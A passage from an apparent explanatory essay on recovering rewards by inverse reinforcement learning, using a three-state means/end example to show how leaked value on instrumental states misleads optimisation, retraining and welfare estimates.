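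If you need both fast learning and a strong optimiser, you can use the estimated value function as a potential, which gives the agent an early signal but no reason to stop partway. In the three-state example, the agent would receive an extra 16.76 for moving from the common state to the means. It would still lose 1 for each step it stayed there, and moving on to the end would add 18.88 − 16.76 = 2.12 to the usual rewards. Returning from the end to the common state would deduct the full 18.88.

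### Retraining after the environment changes

Good behaviour in the original environment is weak evidence of good behaviour after a change. Suppose a recovered reward gives 1 at the means instead of −1. At ε = 1/15, this is below the threshold of 1.25, so the agent behaves perfectly. If ε then falls to 1/30, the threshold falls to 0.645, and the agent stops at the means, where its true reward averages −1 when it could have averaged 0.59. The means still leads to the end as before, but the end is now harder to get back to.

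The empty cupboard was a different kind of failure, in which the means no longer led to the end but the recovered reward still gave it value. You would therefore need to test changes that break the link between means and end, as well as changes that make the end rarer or slower to reach.

Rawat and Rust point out that a model that only summarises behaviour, without recovering a reward, can predict the effects of some policy changes if the policy has varied enough in the past. If drivers have already faced many different tolls, their past choices may be enough to predict how they would respond to another toll within that range. The reward is needed when the change has no close precedent, which is also when leaked value is hardest to detect.

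### Reading off what someone wants

A reward with recomputed shaping is safe to optimise even though it is wrong about ends, but a reward that looks nearly right can be unsafe. In the three-state example, a recovered reward of 1.3 at the means looks like a small mistake, and the recovered reward's correlation with the true reward across the three states is 0.995, yet optimising it leads to the worst policy. It would also mislead anyone who used it to estimate welfare, which is one of the main reasons economists recover preferences. By the recovered reward, a person stuck at the means gets 1.3 per step and one who regularly reaches the end gets about 1.25. The true figures are −1 and 1.12.

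The answer also depends on whose ends you are asking about. In the world with food and water, drinking is only a means to fitness, but the best reward penalises thirst directly. An observer who recovered a penalty for thirst from an agent with that reward would be right about the agent, even though thirst has no direct effect on fitness. According to Marklund and colleagues, evolutionary biologists often explain the desire for food and play in this way. Someone who plays for fun wants to play for its own sake, whatever purpose play served in evolution, so a recovered reward can assign positive value to play without containing any leaked value.
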